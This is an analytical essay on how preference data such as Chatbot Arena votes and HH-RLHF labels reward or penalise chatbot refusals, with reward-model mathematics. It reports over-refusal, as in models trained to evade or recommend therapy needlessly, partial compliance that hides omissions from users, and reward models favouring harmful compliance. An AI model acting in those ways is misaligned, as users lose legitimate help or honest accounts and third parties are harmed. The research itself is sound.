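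Together, the two features are evidence that when two responses on Arena differ in how sexual they are, the more sexual one tends to win, and that outright refusals are only part of the reason. The 57% to 43% split is much narrower than the split on refusals and may reflect people getting the scene they requested, so it doesn't establish that voters reward explicit content in general. Not all of this content is harmful, since a consensual scene between adult characters may break one developer's rules and not another's.

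### How other datasets treat refusals

In some datasets, the preference on harmful requests is the opposite of Arena's. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so the features below are similar but not identical across datasets.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate, ties left out | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
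| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering | −14 | 23% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 | 27% |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Answers informatively instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 | 23% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Fulfils requests that break content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 | 15% |

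HH-RLHF's annotators preferred responses that refused violent or illegal requests, and by about the same margin they marked down responses that dodged a question. These preferences are compatible, since a developer may want a chatbot to decline a phishing request but explain how to "kill" a frozen program. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset made for safety training, the preference for refusing harmful requests was slightly stronger than Arena's preference against refusing.

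PRISM contains about 8,000 conversations in which people from many countries and backgrounds discussed contested subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked responses that avoided these subjects, but also those that asserted definite opinions (a penalty of 8 points), and they preferred a neutral, formal tone (a gain of 9). These results resemble Arena's, but they don't imply that PRISM's annotators would choose the phishing email, because declining to discuss abortion doesn't prevent a crime.

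The figure for Tulu 3, a data mixture used to train a family of open models, could be a misprint, because it is one of two that appear out of order in a table otherwise sorted by size. If it is correct, a widely available training mixture rewards breaking content guidelines.

In Community Alignment, responses to the same prompt seldom differ in whether they refuse. A single model wrote four answers to each prompt, designed to express different values, so the answers differ mainly in what they recommend. Adding this data to a training mixture would do little to strengthen or weaken refusals.

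Developers often combine preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or influence a chatbot in unexpected ways. On Arena, for example, the refusing response wins about 34.5% of decided votes. In HH-RLHF, the response that engages with a violent or illegal request wins about 43%, so the refusal wins about 57%. If a reward model learned from equal numbers of both and could not tell the requests apart, it would fit the average refusal win rate of about 46%, a slight preference for compliance. It would take about 2.2 HH-RLHF labels for every Arena label to cancel that preference, and more to make the model favour refusal.

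Since a reward model also takes the prompt as input, it could instead learn to favour refusals for requests that read like HH-RLHF's and compliance for requests that read like Arena's. Whether the chatbot agreed to write a phishing email might then depend on which dataset the request's wording resembled. This could be harder for a developer to notice than cancelling, because the chatbot would pass any safety test whose prompts resembled HH-RLHF's.

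The sharpest contrast, between refusals in Arena and in HH-RLHF, compares features from different autoencoders that apply to different prompts. Movva and colleagues also ran a more direct comparison, in which a language model judged the same list of features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in Arena and Reddit but lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone raised it in Arena but had the largest negative effect in PRISM. The list did not include refusing harmful requests, so this comparison confirms that the datasets conflict in general but doesn't test whether they conflict over those refusals.

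### Why a similar method missed the pattern

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) searched preference data for unexpected patterns before Movva and colleagues did. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, they show a language model individual pairs with their votes and ask it for principles that would explain each choice, such as picking the more polite response. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies the remaining principles to the dataset, and the method ranks them by how many more votes they predict correctly than incorrectly.

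Movva and colleagues compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, on five of their datasets. They took each method's top ten results per dataset and counted how many significantly predicted the labels. For their own method, 43 out of 50 did, compared with 28 for Inverse Constitutional AI. On Arena, none of Inverse Constitutional AI's ten principles captured the preference for unsafe responses.

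The settings probably explain much of why Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference against refusals. By default, it discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and explicit refusals appear in 8.8%. Even without that rule, its ranking favours weak preferences that apply to nearly all pairs over strong ones that apply to few. On Arena, a principle favouring the overly long response applied to 97.1% of pairs and was right 57.1% of the time, for a net gain of about 14 correct votes per 100 pairs. A principle favouring the response that doesn't refuse would gain only about 5 if it applied to 8.8% of pairs and was right 80% of the time. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the method also missed the preference for headings and lists, even though responses differed in this way in 45% of pairs.

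Findeis and colleagues did find a hint of the pattern when they searched specifically for biases, using 400 candidate principles. The principle of choosing the response that put neutrality ahead of information agreed with 40.8% of the relevant Arena votes and 58.0% of those in PRISM. Evasiveness differs from refusal, but the result shows that their approach can detect something similar when it tests enough candidates.

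*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a later toolkit, found the refusal effect directly. It checked 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 against a fixed list of traits, and an avoidant tone and refusing to answer were both among the five most discouraged. Its measure, strength, runs from −1 to 1 and multiplies how far a trait's agreement with the votes departs from chance by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. Refusing scored −0.05, which looks negligible.

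The strength of −0.05 is small mostly because refusals are rare. If refusing applied to 8.8% of these pairs, that strength implies an agreement score of about −0.57, which means refusals won about 22% of the votes. This matches the estimate from Movva and colleagues' figures, although the two analyses share some data. Voters usually rejected refusals when they appeared, but a developer who saw only the −0.05 could easily conclude that refusals don't matter to voters.

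### A 2026 study that found refusal hardly mattered

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, used only HH-RLHF data and report that 72–73% of both chosen and rejected responses were refusals. They infer that refusal on its own does not strongly affect human preference. This sounds like the opposite of the results above but can't contradict them, because the data included no votes from Arena.

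The overall refusal rate in HH-RLHF need not conflict with Movva and colleagues' finding that its annotators preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, because opposite preferences can cancel out in an overall rate. If annotators reward refusals of dangerous requests and penalise evasive answers to ordinary ones, refusals will appear about equally often among the chosen and the rejected responses. The two 14-point effects in HH-RLHF suggest a pattern like this.

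The 72% refusal rate is also implausibly high, and Oprea and Bâra don't explain how they detected refusals. In the three example pairs they print, the chatbot declines anything in only one of the six final replies, and it then offers ideas anyway. Each HH-RLHF record contains a chosen and a rejected version of a whole conversation, usually identical until the last reply. If the detector searched entire conversations for words such as "sorry", it would have counted the shared part on both sides and produced nearly equal rates whatever the annotators preferred. The average lengths that Oprea and Bâra report, 956 and 940 characters, look more like those of conversations than of single replies.

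The other test found a small effect. A reward model that used only the text had an AUC of 0.74. Adding an indicator for refusal raised this to 0.76, compared with 0.77 for length, 0.79 for similarity to the prompt and 0.80 for toxicity. The text already contained the information needed to identify a refusal, so the increase measures what the indicator added to the text, not how much refusing mattered to the annotators.

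## Why judges mark refusals down

Refusals lose most of Arena's decided votes, but the votes don't show why. Developers need to know the reason before training on these votes. The votes are good training data if voters dislike only needless or rude refusals. But if voters just want harmful responses, such as phishing emails, training on their votes teaches a chatbot to write them.

The simplest explanation is that the judge wanted the content. Even a polite refusal is useless to someone who wants a phishing email. If this explanation is right, judges should mark a response down more when it withholds more of the answer, and less when they have no use for the answer.

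Judges may also reward helpfulness because they were told to, or because they assume they are supposed to. Arena, for example, asks users which answer best fits their needs. If this is why judges mark refusals down, the same people should label responses differently under different instructions, even if their opinion of phishing stays the same.

Another possible explanation is that the refusal itself was bad, because the request was acceptable or because the chatbot lectured the user. If so, we would expect judges not to mark down refusals of plainly harmful requests, and better wording to recover much of the loss in preference.

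Finally, the harm falls on people other than the judge. When a judge asks for a phishing email, for example, the employees who receive it lose their passwords. This can't create a preference for compliance by itself, but it would explain why nothing restrains a preference with another source. If this explanation is right, potential victims would judge the same two responses differently.

### A controlled study of refusals

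*Let Them Down Easy!* tests some of these predictions by assigning people a motive for each query. Its 480 participants in the United States each put two queries to each of four chatbots, producing 3,840 query-response pairs. One query was how to make fire without matches. In the benign version, the participant is preparing for a camping trip, and in the malicious version they are planning a crime and may need to burn the evidence.

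GPT-4o had written five responses to each query in advance. One answered in full, one complied partially and three declined. Of those three, the direct refusal just said no, the explained refusal gave a reason, and the redirection offered related information. Participants rated one response at a time on seven-point scales rather than choosing between two. The table shows how far the average rating for each type of response differed from that for a full answer.

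| Response | Perceived compliance | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial compliance | −1.34 | −1.41 | +1.11 | −0.62 |
| Redirection | −3.13 | −2.74 | +2.27 | −1.71 |
| Explained refusal | −3.39 | −2.68 | +2.31 | −1.45 |
| Direct refusal | −4.18 | −3.45 | +2.85 | −2.36 |

Partial compliance hurt every measure here less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Satisfaction also roughly tracked how much help participants thought they had received, as you would expect if people mainly care about getting the content.

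The direct refusals contained no lecture and did worst, so a preachy tone can't be the main problem. Adding an explanation recovered 0.77 of the 3.45 points of lost satisfaction, or about a fifth. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises other user studies as finding that people generally prefer refusals with explanations and alternatives over bare denials.

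The experiment didn't compare respectful explanations with condescending ones, though, and condescension may be common. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user. Some Arena users could well have voted against refusals because they felt blamed.

The result for partial compliance also needs a caveat. The study defines it as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer, given without disclosing that anything was left out. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than an explained refusal, which suggests that many didn't notice the omission. On Arena, a full answer would often appear beside it and make the omission obvious. A developer might also object to a chatbot that hides that it is withholding something.

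### Whether the motive mattered

The study reports that the user's motive had almost no effect on ratings of ethical appropriateness. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in those ratings, and the motive for 0.04%. The researchers conclude that developers should focus more on how chatbots refuse than on detecting bad intent.

But the 0.04% is an average over full answers and refusals. A malicious motive slightly lowered the ratings of full answers and raised those of most refusals, so the two effects largely cancelled out. We can calculate the average rating for each combination of motive and response type from the study's published regressions, assuming equal numbers of full answers for each motive, as in the planned design.

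| Response | Satisfaction, benign motive | Satisfaction, malicious motive | Appropriateness, benign motive | Appropriateness, malicious motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

When a request had a benign motive, participants rated a direct refusal about 3 points less appropriate than a full answer. When the motive was malicious, the gap shrank by nearly half, to about 1.7 points.

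The researchers conclude almost the opposite from one of these regressions, that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign motives. But the regression can't determine the coefficients they rely on. It includes a variable for whether the response suited the motive, which in this design depends entirely on the motive and the response. Infinitely many sets of coefficients therefore fit the data equally well. The table avoids this problem because all of those sets give the same average for each combination of motive and response.

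Even so, participants playing a malicious role rated a full answer as more appropriate than any refusal. But the queries were mild. The researchers worded all of them neutrally and screened the responses for harmful content. For example, someone who plans to spread lies about vaccines asks how vaccines work and gets an accurate explanation. Refusing that question would be odd whatever the motive. The experiment therefore tests over-refusal more than it tests how people judge refusals of harmful requests, such as a request to write a phishing email.

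The participants had no real use for the answers, yet they rated their satisfaction with direct refusals at only about 2 out of 7. A judge can therefore mark a refusal down without personally wanting the content. However, the researchers asked how well the response served the stated motive and described frustration partly as being blocked from a goal. They were in effect asking participants to judge as if they wanted the content, and they couldn't check how well people kept to their roles.

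The wording of the questions also affected the ratings. A direct refusal lost 3.45 points on satisfaction but 2.36 on appropriateness, where the question asked participants to weigh helpfulness against potential harm. The same people rated the same responses on both questions, so asking about harm seems to reduce the penalty without removing it.

### What chatbots and reward models favoured

The researchers also put all 45 of their queries to nine chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. They added 440 requests from another dataset that sound harmful but have an innocent explanation. Each chatbot received every request with no stated motive, with a benign motive and with a malicious one.

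The chatbots often answered the mild queries when the motive was benign and refused more when it was malicious. OpenAI's GPT-4 models used direct refusals the most, Claude tended to redirect, and OLMo 2, an open model, was the most cautious overall. The chatbots used partial compliance less than any other way of holding back, especially when the motive was malicious.

The researchers then scored all five types of response with five widely used reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. On the mild queries, adding a malicious motive reversed most of these rankings, so that direct and explained refusals scored highest instead of full answers and partial compliance. The human participants changed their judgments much less and never ranked a refusal highest.

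Reward models get their preferences from training, so at least some of the labels behind these models must favour refusing people with bad intentions. But on the harmful-sounding requests, two of the reward models ranked full compliance first even when the motive was malicious. A developer's choice of reward model could therefore determine whether training rewards the phishing email or the refusal.

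Partial compliance often got the lowest score of the four ways of holding back. The researchers say this conflicts with what users prefer, and suggest that it partly explains why chatbots seldom use partial compliance. But the low scores may be reasonable, because a vague answer is worse than a full one when the request is acceptable, and less honest than an open refusal when it is dangerous.

### How instructions changed the labels

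If judges reward helpfulness because of their instructions, changing the instructions should change the labels. Two projects from 2022 show how large the change can be. They may not reflect how the two companies behind them collect labels today, but the dataset from one of them, HH-RLHF, is still in use.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the two separate tasks Anthropic used to collect the HH-RLHF dataset. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for assistance and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that red-teamers decided for themselves what counted as harmful. Anthropic then trained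 its reward model to score the response chosen as more harmful below the other one.

Suppose a worker compares the phishing email with a polite refusal. In the helpfulness task they would probably pick the email, because it does what they asked. In the red-teaming task they would also pick it, because it is more harmful. The first choice becomes a label in favour of the email, and the second a label against it.

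Movva and colleagues' automated search found that the HH-RLHF labels favour refusing violent or illegal requests. In the red-teaming part of the data, workers marked the more harmful response and Anthropic decided that the less harmful one should win, so these labels don't show that the workers liked the refusals.

Bai and colleagues report that reward models trained mainly on labels from one of the two tasks did much worse than chance on labels from the other. A model that had learned nothing relevant would score at chance, so these models had learned nearly the opposite of the preferences in the other task's labels. The requests differed as well as the instructions, so this result can't isolate the effect of the instructions. But the tasks shared at least some workers, since Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to the helpfulness task.

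Anthropic had first tried a more natural instruction, asking red-teamers to provoke harmful behaviour but choose the less harmful response. This confused some of them, and they made errors. Arena's voters face a similar choice when they ask for a phishing email and then compare it with a refusal, but nobody tells them to prefer the less harmful response. If paid workers sometimes failed to reward refusals of their own requests despite explicit instructions, few volunteers are likely to reward them unprompted.

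Asking workers to pick the more harmful response caused a different problem. The conversation continued from whichever response they picked, so it had usually turned harmful after the first exchange, and the reward model was trained on few examples of good responses to harmful requests. It learned what to avoid, and "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score. Some of the resulting chatbots recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. *Constitutional AI*, a later Anthropic paper from 2022, also says that crowdworkers' labels rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. Anthropic's labels thus produced over-refusal, the opposite of what one would expect from Arena's votes.

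*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-like model. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

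A contractor who followed both sets of instructions would rank the phishing email above the refusal during training and below it during evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues didn't have the same pairs ranked under both sets, so the size of the effect is unknown. But OpenAI clearly didn't treat rankings as a fixed measure of its contractors' preferences. The training labels on harmful requests would have resembled Arena's votes because of the instructions, not because the contractors wanted phishing emails.

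### Human and model judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges because they are fast and cheap. A model judge has no use for a phishing email and can't feel insulted, so comparing its choices with people's might show how much those motives affect human votes. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, made this comparison by giving the same 49,938 Arena pairs to GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Each model saw the prompt and both anonymous responses, then chose the better one or declared a tie.

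| Type of response | Win, human voters | Win, GPT-4o | Win, Llama 3 | Human win, ties left out | GPT-4o win, ties left out | Llama 3 win, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 46% | 50% | 52% | 51% | 52% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% | 26% | 31% | 27% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% | 14% | 38% | 32% |

The first three columns count ties, which exaggerates the difference between people and models. Human voters declared ties for 41% of ethical refusals, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 15% for Llama 3, and a judge that declares fewer ties awards more wins to every type of response. With ties left out, win rates for normal responses and technical refusals are nearly the same across the three judges, but ethical refusals still won more than twice as large a share of decisions from the models as from people.

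Pairs in which both chatbots refused could explain part of this gap, but not most of it. One refusal must win such a pair unless the judge declares a tie, and the earlier calculation from Pasch's vote counts implied that about a quarter of ethical refusals faced another refusal. If GPT-4o never declared a tie in those pairs, they would supply 12.5 of its 31 wins per 100 ethical refusals. The remaining 18.5 wins would come from the 75 cases where the other chatbot answered. That is a win rate of about 25%, compared with 4% among human voters when a refusal faced a normal response.

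Pasch also ran similar regressions but did not control for which chatbot wrote each response. An ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points with human voters, 12 with GPT-4o and 23 with Llama 3. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively. The penalty was larger for ethical refusals than for technical ones with human voters, but smaller with both models.

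The vote counts don't show whether people punish ethical refusals more because they feel judged or because the competing answers are better. The model judges were given the same competing answers. If the quality of those answers were the whole explanation, the models should also have marked ethical refusals down more, and they didn't. This makes it more likely that people's reactions to ethical refusals are part of the explanation.

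The difference between model and human ratings doesn't prove that users feel insulted. The models may have learned to rate harmful answers lower, which would raise the ratings of ethical refusals but not technical ones. Pasch favours this explanation and attributes it to safety training, but did not test it. Because developers have trained model judges to favour some refusals, their ratings aren't a neutral baseline. They can show that the human pattern isn't inevitable, but not which human motive the models lack.

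Even so, both models rejected ethical refusals more often than they chose them, so a judge with no personal interest in the content can also prefer compliance, as the role-playing participants did. Many of the refused prompts were also harmless enough that the refusal deserved to be marked down, so part of every judge's penalty probably reflects over-refusal.

### Judges who bear none of the harm

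None of these studies varied who would be harmed. The malicious roles in *Let Them Down Easy!* included a blackmailer and the organiser of a Ponzi scheme, but the victims were always imaginary strangers. GPT-4o and Llama 3 would not be harmed by a phishing email either, yet they penalised ethical refusals less than people did. Having no stake in the harm therefore doesn't by itself produce a penalty as large as Arena's.

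Anthropic's red-teamers also bore none of the harm, but they could still pick out the harmful response when that was their task. Arena voters may favour harmful responses mainly because they have no reason to count harm against a response, rather than because they fail to recognise it. Instructions can give voters a reason, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from their having no stake and how much comes from the site's instructions.

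People may answer differently when they think about rules instead of their own requests. After rating the responses, participants in *Let Them Down Easy!* chose which of four kinds of content chatbots should refuse: offensive language, dangerous topics, privacy violations and false information. On average they chose more than one, even though they had just marked down individual refusals, including refusals of requests with malicious motives. They may have answered the general question as members of the public and the individual ones as users. But the queries were so mild that participants could also have supported refusing dangerous requests without considering any of these dangerous.

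An Arena user could have several reasons to vote for the phishing email over a refusal. To distinguish between them, researchers could show the same pairs of responses to the users who requested the emails, to strangers and to employees of the targeted companies, and tell half of each group to consider harm. If strangers chose the refusal without being told to consider harm, the original users probably voted for the email because they wanted it. If strangers chose the refusal only when told to consider harm, a developer could get different labels from the same crowd by changing the instructions.

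## What one reward score does with conflicting judgments

Developers often pool labels collected from different people, or under different instructions, and train one reward model on them. That model has to give each response a single score, even if the judges disagreed completely.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer has many labels on the phishing request, with no ties. Ordinary users supplied 80% of them and chose the email over the refusal 90% of the time. Safety annotators, paid to watch for harm, supplied the other 20% and chose the email 5% of the time. The share of labels favouring the email is

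0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.73

If the reward model cannot tell who supplied a label, its best prediction is 73%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that corresponds to a gap of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99, between the two scores. The users' labels alone would produce a gap of 2.2 in favour of the email, and the annotators' labels alone would produce a gap of 2.9 in favour of the refusal.

The annotators more than halve the users' gap but don't reverse it. If they supply a share s of the labels, the gap reaches zero when

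0.90(1 − s) + 0.05s = 0.5

which gives an s of about 47%. They need to supply nearly as many labels as the users do. Stronger convictions would hardly help, because annotators who never once chose the email would still need 44%. A label records which response won, so an annotator who thinks the email would ruin lives moves the score no further than one who slightly prefers the refusal.

### From the score to the chatbot

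Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive DPO from the formula for the chatbot that best satisfies the RLHF objective. With only two possible responses, that formula becomes

odds of complying after training = starting odds × e^(gap/β)

Here β is again the weight on staying near the starting model. Suppose that model writes the email 1% of the time, so its odds are 1 to 99. With a gap of 0.99, training raises compliance to about 2.7% when β is 1 and about 99.5% when β is 0.1. The table repeats the calculation for other mixtures of labels.

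| Labels from safety annotators | Labels favouring the email | Compliance after training, β = 1 | Compliance after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73% | 2.7% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 64.5% | 1.8% | 80% |
| 40% | 56% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 47% | 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

With a small β, a modest change in who supplies the labels can change the chatbot's behaviour almost completely.

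Some developers have several people label each pair and keep only the majority verdict. If three judges drawn at random from the 80/20 mixture labelled each pair, the email would win about 82% of the verdicts, and the gap would grow from 0.99 to 1.5. Larger panels would push the email's share towards 100%, and the annotators' dissent would disappear from the data.

Reward models may overstate the preference in a divided vote even without this step. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. About 5% of the disagreements the researchers examined were over whether to comply or refuse, such as a disagreement over a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. Reward models favoured one response about as strongly when annotators were divided as when they agreed. This held even when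 the researchers trained them on every annotator's label, which in theory should have produced smaller score gaps between the responses in divisive pairs.

### Why training may not get that far

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) compared real chatbots with the formula's prediction by measuring how often they gave the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one. Open models of the time, such as Llama 2 7B Chat, mostly did this on fewer than 60% of pairs, 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training would have achieved. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model had ranked in the wrong order.

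This suggests that a strong habit of refusing could persist despite labels that favour compliance. But the measure differs from the chance of complying, because a chatbot can word a phishing email in many ways. Any particular email may have a low probability even if the chatbot almost always complies.

Methods like PPO also have a problem with rare responses, because the chatbot learns from responses it generates itself. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the responses a chatbot is likely to give all score about the same. If the chatbot refuses 99% of the time, nearly all the scored responses are refusals, and in the two-response example the variance of the scores is only about a twenty-fifth of what it would be if the chatbot complied half the time. This can delay the shift towards compliance but doesn't reverse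 it.

The formula also assumes that training can set the probability of every response separately. In a real chatbot the same parameters produce all the responses, so changing one probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third, DPO makes the first response more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. This happens even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

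Labels that reward answering harmless questions might also make the chatbot more willing to write phishing emails than the phishing labels alone would. The formula indicates what the objective rewards, but only training experiments can measure how much safety a real chatbot loses.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the example, the hidden context is whether a user or a safety annotator supplied the label, but it could also be the judge's instructions or income. Siththaranjan et al. imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly well-off users vote against information about a grant for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which saves most users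 a little reading but seriously harms the few who could have used the grant.

They prove that when context is hidden, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is its average chance of winning against the other responses:

B(a) = average over b of P(a preferred to b)

The term "Borda count" comes from an eighteenth-century voting method in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below it. With only two responses, the majority's choice gets the higher count, as in the phishing example, but with three, another response can score highest.

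Suppose a chatbot could also comply partially, by describing how phishing emails work without writing a usable one, and that judges rank the three responses like this:

| Share of judges | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Full email | Partial compliance | Refusal |
| 30% | Partial compliance | Refusal | Full email |
| 10% | Refusal | Partial compliance | Full email |

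The full email beats each alternative by 60% to 40%, so its average win rate is 60%. Partial compliance loses to the full email but beats the refusal by 90% to 10%, for an average of 65%. The refusal averages 25%. Partial compliance therefore gets the highest score, although most judges prefer the full email to it. (These win rates match an abstract example that Siththaranjan and colleagues use in a proof.)

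The reason lies in how the loss works. At the lowest loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference. For the Bradley-Terry loss, this happens when every response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins:

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

Under the formula, the response with the higher score has a higher predicted win rate against any given opponent, and so a higher average. Partial compliance has a higher actual average than the full email, so its score must be higher too. In this example, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for partial compliance, 1.03 for the full email and 0 for the refusal. They predict that partial compliance beats the full email 54% of the time, but only 40% of judges prefer it.

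*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. It explains that the Borda count favours responses that are broadly acceptable over ones that divide people. If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority verdict, however, the ranking follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals a response beats. The full phishing email beats both of its rivals, so this step, which looks like routine data cleaning, would move it to first place.

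The Borda result also depends on which responses the judges compared, because a response's win rate against each opponent counts in proportion to how often that opponent appears. With the rankings above, partial compliance comes first only if refusals make up more than a quarter of the responses. If chatbots refused less often than that, the full email would score highest, even if every judge's ranking stayed the same.

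Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. The 60% who want the full email could vote for the refusal whenever they compared it with partial compliance. Partial compliance would then average 35%, and the full email would come first. Few Arena users probably plan that far ahead, but a group that wanted to influence a chatbot's training could vote this way.

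### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In one version, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Another version assigns probabilities to ten fixed score levels. The spread is meant to represent disagreement between judges, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as labels accumulate.

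A developer can then choose cautiously by comparing responses at the low end of their score ranges. Suppose the email's score has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while the refusal's has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The email has the higher mean, but at the first percentile, 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, the refusal scores higher, at −0.70 against −1.33.

This works only if the model assigns the wide spread to the email. The refusal divides judges too, because users dislike it as much as annotators dislike the email. With labels on just these two responses, the data don't determine which has the wider spread, so the cautious choice could just as easily be the email. Comparisons with many other responses can help, since a divisive response will sometimes beat very good ones and sometimes lose to poor ones. In a small simulation, the method correctly found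 the options whose value depended on hidden context, but the harmful response may not be the more divisive one.

### A test on mixed labels

The researchers tested the method on HH-RLHF. They trained reward models based on Llama 2 7B using the dataset's helpfulness labels, its harmlessness labels, or both. Each model then scored 187 pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The table shows how often each model preferred the harmful response, and how often it agreed with the labels in a separate helpfulness test.

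| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful response | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

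The reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred harmful responses at a rate roughly halfway between those of the two single-purpose models. Two models that learned a range of scores did slightly worse than this ordinary model until the researchers used the scores to choose cautiously. The better of the two then chose the harmful response in 25 of 187 cases (13.4%), compared with 47 for the ordinary model, a difference that is unlikely to be luck. The other chose it in 38 cases, and a difference of nine could easily be chance. Choosing cautiously lowered agreement on helpfulness by about two points.

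The models' scores also showed that the labels were mixed. For the version with a mean and spread, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in scores after training only on helpfulness labels, and 77% after training only on harmlessness labels. After training on both, they explained 53%, and the rest came from the spread, which represents hidden context.

But the researchers had to create much of the hidden context themselves. In the original data, the prompt was enough to predict which kind of judgment applied, so a reward model scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary ones by helpfulness, which is more or less what a developer would want. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data for the opposite aim. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human label only 63% of the time when it judged by the same aim as the original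 worker.

The 73% in the invented example also depends on users and annotators judging requests that the reward model can't tell apart. The experiment covered only reward models, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on these scores would behave.

Zhang and colleagues later got less encouraging results from the mean-and-spread method. It predicted annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time on their two datasets, compared with 65% to 68% for ordinary Bradley-Terry models. Their improved version matched the ordinary models, at 66% and 68%, and was somewhat better than chance at identifying divisive pairs. But they trained it on judgments from several annotators per pair, including how strongly each preferred one response, whereas Arena normally has one vote per pair and no record of how strong the preference was.

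### Whose judgment counts

The Borda result assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can score every response independently. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can lead a model to score one response below another even when every annotator preferred the first. The Borda result therefore describes what pooling labels does in principle better than it predicts how any particular reward model will behave.

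Even with perfect data, votes can't show which response would do the most good on average. Suppose half the judges would gain 3 units of benefit from a response and the other half would lose 1, an average gain of 1. If instead half would gain 1 and half would lose 3, the average would be a loss of 1. The votes would split evenly in both cases, so no method could distinguish the two cases using only the votes.

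Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average benefit users can lose because of this missing information. Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case, but RLHF and DPO can do much worse than the best possible method, especially when there is a limit on how far the chatbot may move from its starting model. The average covers only the people whose preferences the votes sample, so even a method that maximised it would leave out the phishing email's victims unless some judge voted on their behalf.

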